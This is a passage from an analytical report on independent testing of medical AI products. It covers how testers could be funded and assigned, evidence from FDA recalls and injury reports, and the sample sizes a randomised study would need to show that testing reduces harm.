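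Some testers need months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for such cases. A team like METR's at Anthropic could stay for two or three years before another took over, though a long stay gives evaluators time to become as close to the company as PIP's auditors did.

Developers would object most strongly to showing their products to a tester that they had not chosen and that might also work for a rival. The fund could let them reject a tester for a documented conflict of interest, but if rejections were unlimited, they could keep rejecting testers until they got a lenient one. Confidential computing would ease the worry about disclosure for simple models, but private auditors may need security clearances to see evidence that affects national security. *Outsider Oversight* warns that nondisclosure agreements can compromise auditors hired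 by technology companies. The fund could write a standard nondisclosure agreement that covered code and patient records but not test results.

Pooling the fees would not remove every conflict of interest, because a tester could still sell consulting to the developer or hope to be hired by it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends restrictions on other services, public registers of interests and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit.

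Without a new law, the companies in the White House accord could pay into a shared fund and let an outside body assign their auditors. Anthropic already favours public or pooled funding. A voluntary pool would be fragile, though, because a company could leave after its first bad report.

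## Whether tested AI products have a better safety record

Pooled fees and randomly chosen testers might lead testers to report results more honestly, but patients benefit only if testing leads to safer products. The question is whether the same products would have done less harm if an independent lab had tested them first.

Researchers want to know how much testing reduces the harm an AI product does, on average. But each product reaches patients either tested or untested, so they can't observe how much harm the same product would have done in the other case. They can compare tested products with untested ones, but the comparison is fair only if the two groups would have done equally well if neither had been tested.

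### How testing could prevent harm or cause it

A test protects patients only if somebody acts on it, which could happen in several ways:

- The developer drops a product that did badly, or a regulator refuses to allow it.
- The developer repairs a fault before launch.
- A hospital limits the product to the patients for whom it worked.
- A buyer reads the results and chooses a better product.

Testing can also do harm, for instance by making doctors trust a product too much. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an experiment in which systematically biased AI lowered 457 clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations added to the images did not significantly protect them. The experiment did not involve reports from testing labs, but a favorable report could make clinicians even less likely to question a product's output.

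A lab's report may also be of little use. Under a 1997 law, American manufacturers can send applications for many lower-risk devices to a private reviewer accredited by the FDA. Miller, Blanks and Yagi (2023) found in *The 510(k) Third Party Review Program* that FDA staff often had to repeat the reviewers' work. In 2021 the agency withdrew one firm's accreditation for misrepresenting the identity and qualifications of its final reviewer. These firms review documents and do not test products, but a careless lab could mislead hospitals in the same way.

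Another drawback of testing is delay. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) used differences between American and European device rules to weigh what buyers learn from testing against what they lose by waiting. They studied stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. In an article for the London School of Economics, they estimate that the total benefit peaks when stent trials last at least 16 to 17 months longer than the old European rules required. The best delay for AI is probably shorter, since developers might replace a model before such a long trial ended.

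Whether testing prevents more injuries than it allows depends partly on how long hospitals would otherwise use the bad products. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers finish 100 products, of which 90 each prevent two serious injuries a month and ten each cause five. A lab takes three months to test them and catches all ten bad ones. During the delay, 90 × 2 × 3 = 540 injuries occur that the good products would have prevented. If hospitals would otherwise have used the bad products for two years, the lab prevents 10 × 5 × 24 = 1,200 injuries, more than twice as many as the delay allowed. If hospitals would have noticed the faults within six months, the lab prevents only 300, and testing does more harm than good. Epic's sepsis alarm had been on sale for about three years before outsiders published its error rates, so the longer period is realistic for at least some products.

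Developers may also tune a product to a test they know, which raises its score without any benefit to patients.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Most of the available evidence concerns recalls, in which a manufacturer withdraws or corrects a device already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a November 2024 search of the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices found 182 recalls, which involved 60 of the devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function.

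Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance. That is about double the share for all devices that reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires similarity to an existing device. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* mistakenly describes this as double the recall rate. Lee and colleagues' figures imply that 3.4% of AI devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reports that 12.6% of 510(k) devices of all kinds had a recall within nine years. The periods differ, but these figures give no reason to think that AI devices are recalled at twice the rate.

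The recalls may have come early partly because many of the devices were new. Yearly counts in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) suggest that the FDA had authorised roughly a third of them since the start of 2023. Those devices had not been on sale long enough to have a late recall.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the FDA's summary of each device reported any clinical validation. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Recalled devices without reported validation averaged 3.4 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with validation on past data and 2.0 for those with a prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time.

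Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern among 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by the end of August 2024.

| Clinical study, according to FDA documents | Devices | Devices with a recall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None carried out | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
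| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one, but the gap shrank when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. For a typical device in their model, the risk of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study, 4.9% without one and 5.4% if the documents did not include this information. The ranges around these estimates overlap so much that there may be no real difference. However, their statistical method pulls weak effects towards zero, so it may have understated a real difference.

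Because both studies used the FDA's public list of AI devices, they covered many of the same products and confirm each other less strongly than they seem to.

### Other explanations for the difference

Whether a device included hardware mattered more in Ren and colleagues' data than whether it had a clinical study. Of the devices that combined software with hardware, 12.1% had a recall, compared with 2.1% of those that were only software. Suppose that clinical studies made no difference at all, but 57% of the devices without a study included hardware and only 5% of those with a study did. The expected recall rates would be

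0.57 × 12.1% + 0.43 × 2.1% = 7.8%, and

0.05 × 12.1% + 0.95 × 2.1% = 2.6%,

which are exactly the rates in the table. The real mix was probably less extreme, but hardware could account for much of the gap. Ren and colleagues adjusted for it, while Lee and colleagues did not.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Hardware may also help explain the gap, because large manufacturers sell many of the scanners on the FDA's list. Alshahrani counted 399 authorisations for imaging systems, 288 of them held by seven big firms.

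Many recalls had little to do with the AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting* lists 113 recalls of 40 devices, for reasons including low battery life, a probe handle that could crack and grease that left marks on head scans. About three-quarters involved software, but these included slow start-ups and lost images. A lab that ran the model on stored records would have missed most such faults. It would have been more likely to catch one product's low sensitivity, which delayed diagnosis and treatment.

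The clinical studies were also quite different from independent lab tests. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 505 studies that Ren and colleagues later counted. Only 12 were randomised, 41 were prospective but not randomised, 193 used past data, and the rest did not specify a design. Developers often run or pay for such studies. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 registered trials of AI devices that Abulibdeh and colleagues found. A developer that pays for a good study may also write better software and train users more thoroughly, so its products might be safer even if the study itself had no effect.

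Other differences between devices could hide a real benefit of testing. The FDA requires clinical trials for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and Dubin and colleagues found that devices approved this way had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices. The trials are unlikely to have made these devices less safe. Regulators demand more evidence for devices that can do more harm, and they monitor those devices more closely after approval.

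People are also more likely to find faults in widely used products. If hospitals prefer products with published validation, those products could have more recalls simply because more hospitals use them.

Finally, a recall does not measure harm. A company that looks hard for faults and corrects them early may have more recalls than one that ignores complaints. Lee and colleagues could not count repairs that companies made through ordinary software updates. Their data also exclude products that the FDA does not regulate as devices, such as billing software.

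### Reports of injuries and malfunctions

The FDA also collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. The *Benefit-Risk Reporting* study found 489 for its 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98%, but this cannot be right, because the four largest product categories in their table add up to only 82%.

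A large number of reports does not mean that a product is dangerous. Babic and colleagues had no figures for how often people used each device, and they point out that some manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting. Two of the reports concerned deaths, but neither indicated that the device had caused the death. None of the 943 reports recorded where the event happened. The reporting categories also suit a broken part better than a model that works poorly for one group of patients, a problem doctors may not notice from individual cases.

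Reports of problems with the TruDi Navigation System increased after its developer added AI, according to Reuters. The system shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In about three years on the market without AI, it drew seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Over the next four years there were at least 100 reports, including at least ten injuries. Unless people also became more willing to report problems, use of the system would have had to grow about ninefold to account for the whole increase. The reports are unconfirmed, and the product's owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the system or its AI to any injury. Outsiders don't know the number of operations, so they cannot calculate how the injury rate changed. They also cannot tell whether a lab would have found a fault.

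Even a clearly bad test result may not reliably predict what happens to patients. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a language model that advised staff at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of these reached the final notes. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days, and investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the model. A lab that saw only the first result might reasonably have advised against using the product.

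### Whether lab results changed anything

Some evidence suggests that outside tests lead developers to fix their products. OpenAI fixed weaknesses that the UK's AI Security Institute had found, and the Swiss company Unique adjusted its research assistant after a test in Singapore. Both accounts come from the developers, and neither includes a measurement of how much less harm the product did afterwards.

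No lab described here has published a case in which a hospital bought or rejected a product because of the lab's report. Other evidence about buyers is discouraging. *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025) reports that health systems often rely on real-world or anecdotal evidence when they introduce AI. Angus and colleagues note that bad evaluations of health apps do not appear to have slowed the market's growth, though researchers have evaluated only a tiny fraction of these apps. More than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version of Epic's sepsis alarm four years after the Michigan study.

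There is no direct evidence that testing by any of these labs has improved patients' health or reduced injuries. Sebin and Karaman Sebin conclude that evidence that AI safeguards of any kind reduce harm to patients "remains limited", but they do not think hospitals should wait for better evidence before introducing them.

Some successes may be invisible because most labs keep results confidential. If a developer quietly abandoned a dangerous product after a bad test, patients would benefit, but the benefit would not appear in any recall or injury report.

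### How many products a study would need

Suppose that 6% of untested products have a recall and that testing cuts this to 3%. A study with 80% power has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of products needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

= 7.84 × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.03²

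≈ 745.

The study would therefore need about 750 tested and 750 untested products. Britain's AI Airlock has tested 11, and Singapore's programme has tested 30. TEF-Health had signed contracts for 158 services by August 2026, but many were for advice rather than testing.

The American market may be too small for such a study. Alshahrani counted 1,614 authorisations of AI devices between 1995 and June 2026, but many were for new versions of the same product, and grouping them left only about 1,195 distinct devices. The FDA granted 335 authorisations in 2025. At that rate, recruiting 1,500 products would take four and a half years, even if every developer agreed to take part and every authorisation was for a different product.

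The assumption that testing halves recalls is also optimistic. If testing reduced the recall rate from 6% to 5%, the study would need about 8,100 products in each group.

A lab therefore can't prove much by pointing to its own record. If it tested 30 products, there would be a 16% chance (0.94³⁰) that none had a recall, even if testing had no effect and the recall rate was 6%. If testing halved the rate, the chance would be 40%.

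### A lottery for free tests

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state's safety agency had randomly chosen for inspection with 409 that were eligible but not inspected. Injury rates fell by 9.4% relative to the uninspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. According to HealthDay's *Workplace inspections reduce job injuries and related costs*, the injury data came from the workers' compensation system, so the researchers did not have to rely on the inspectors' own view of their success.

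A similar study of AI products could offer free tests to more developers than the lab could serve at once. There may be enough interest, since 51 products applied for the seven places in the second phase of Britain's Airlock. The study could work like this:

1. Researchers recruit products that no hospital has adopted yet and group them by medical risk and expected use.
2. Within each group, they draw lots. Half of the developers get an independent test immediately, and the others are promised a free one when the study ends.
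3. The lab tests a fixed version of each product against a plan written in advance. It sends the results to the developer and to every hospital considering the product.
4. For two years, hospitals record how often they use each product. Reviewers who do not know which products the lab tested check a random sample of patients' records for missed diagnoses, wrong treatments and injuries.
5. The researchers compare the two groups as originally drawn, including products whose developers refused the test or abandoned the launch.

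The last step matters because a study that left out abandoned products would miss one of the main ways testing could help. But abandoning a product might also harm patients who would have benefited from it. For a sepsis alarm, the researchers should therefore follow every patient at risk of sepsis in the hospitals that planned to use it, whether or not the alarm was switched on. They would then also count any harm from delaying the alarm's use.

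Regular checks of patients' records would find problems that never lead to a recall. Because these problems are more common than recalls, a study could include fewer products. If reviewers found a serious fault in 20% of untested products and 10% of tested ones, about 200 products in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Following more patients per product would measure each product's harm more precisely, but it could not make up for having too few products.

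The study would need more products because some developers would not stick to the plan. If 10% of developers offered a test refused it and 10% of the others bought one elsewhere, the difference between the groups would shrink to about 80% of its full size. The study would then need roughly 1 / 0.8² = 1.56 times as many products, or just over 300 in each group.

With more money, the researchers could add a third group of products whose test results went only to the developers. If those products became as safe as the ones whose results went to hospitals, most of the benefit would probably come from developers fixing their products. If they did not, hospitals' access to the results would matter too, and a lab that kept its reports private would lose part of the benefit.
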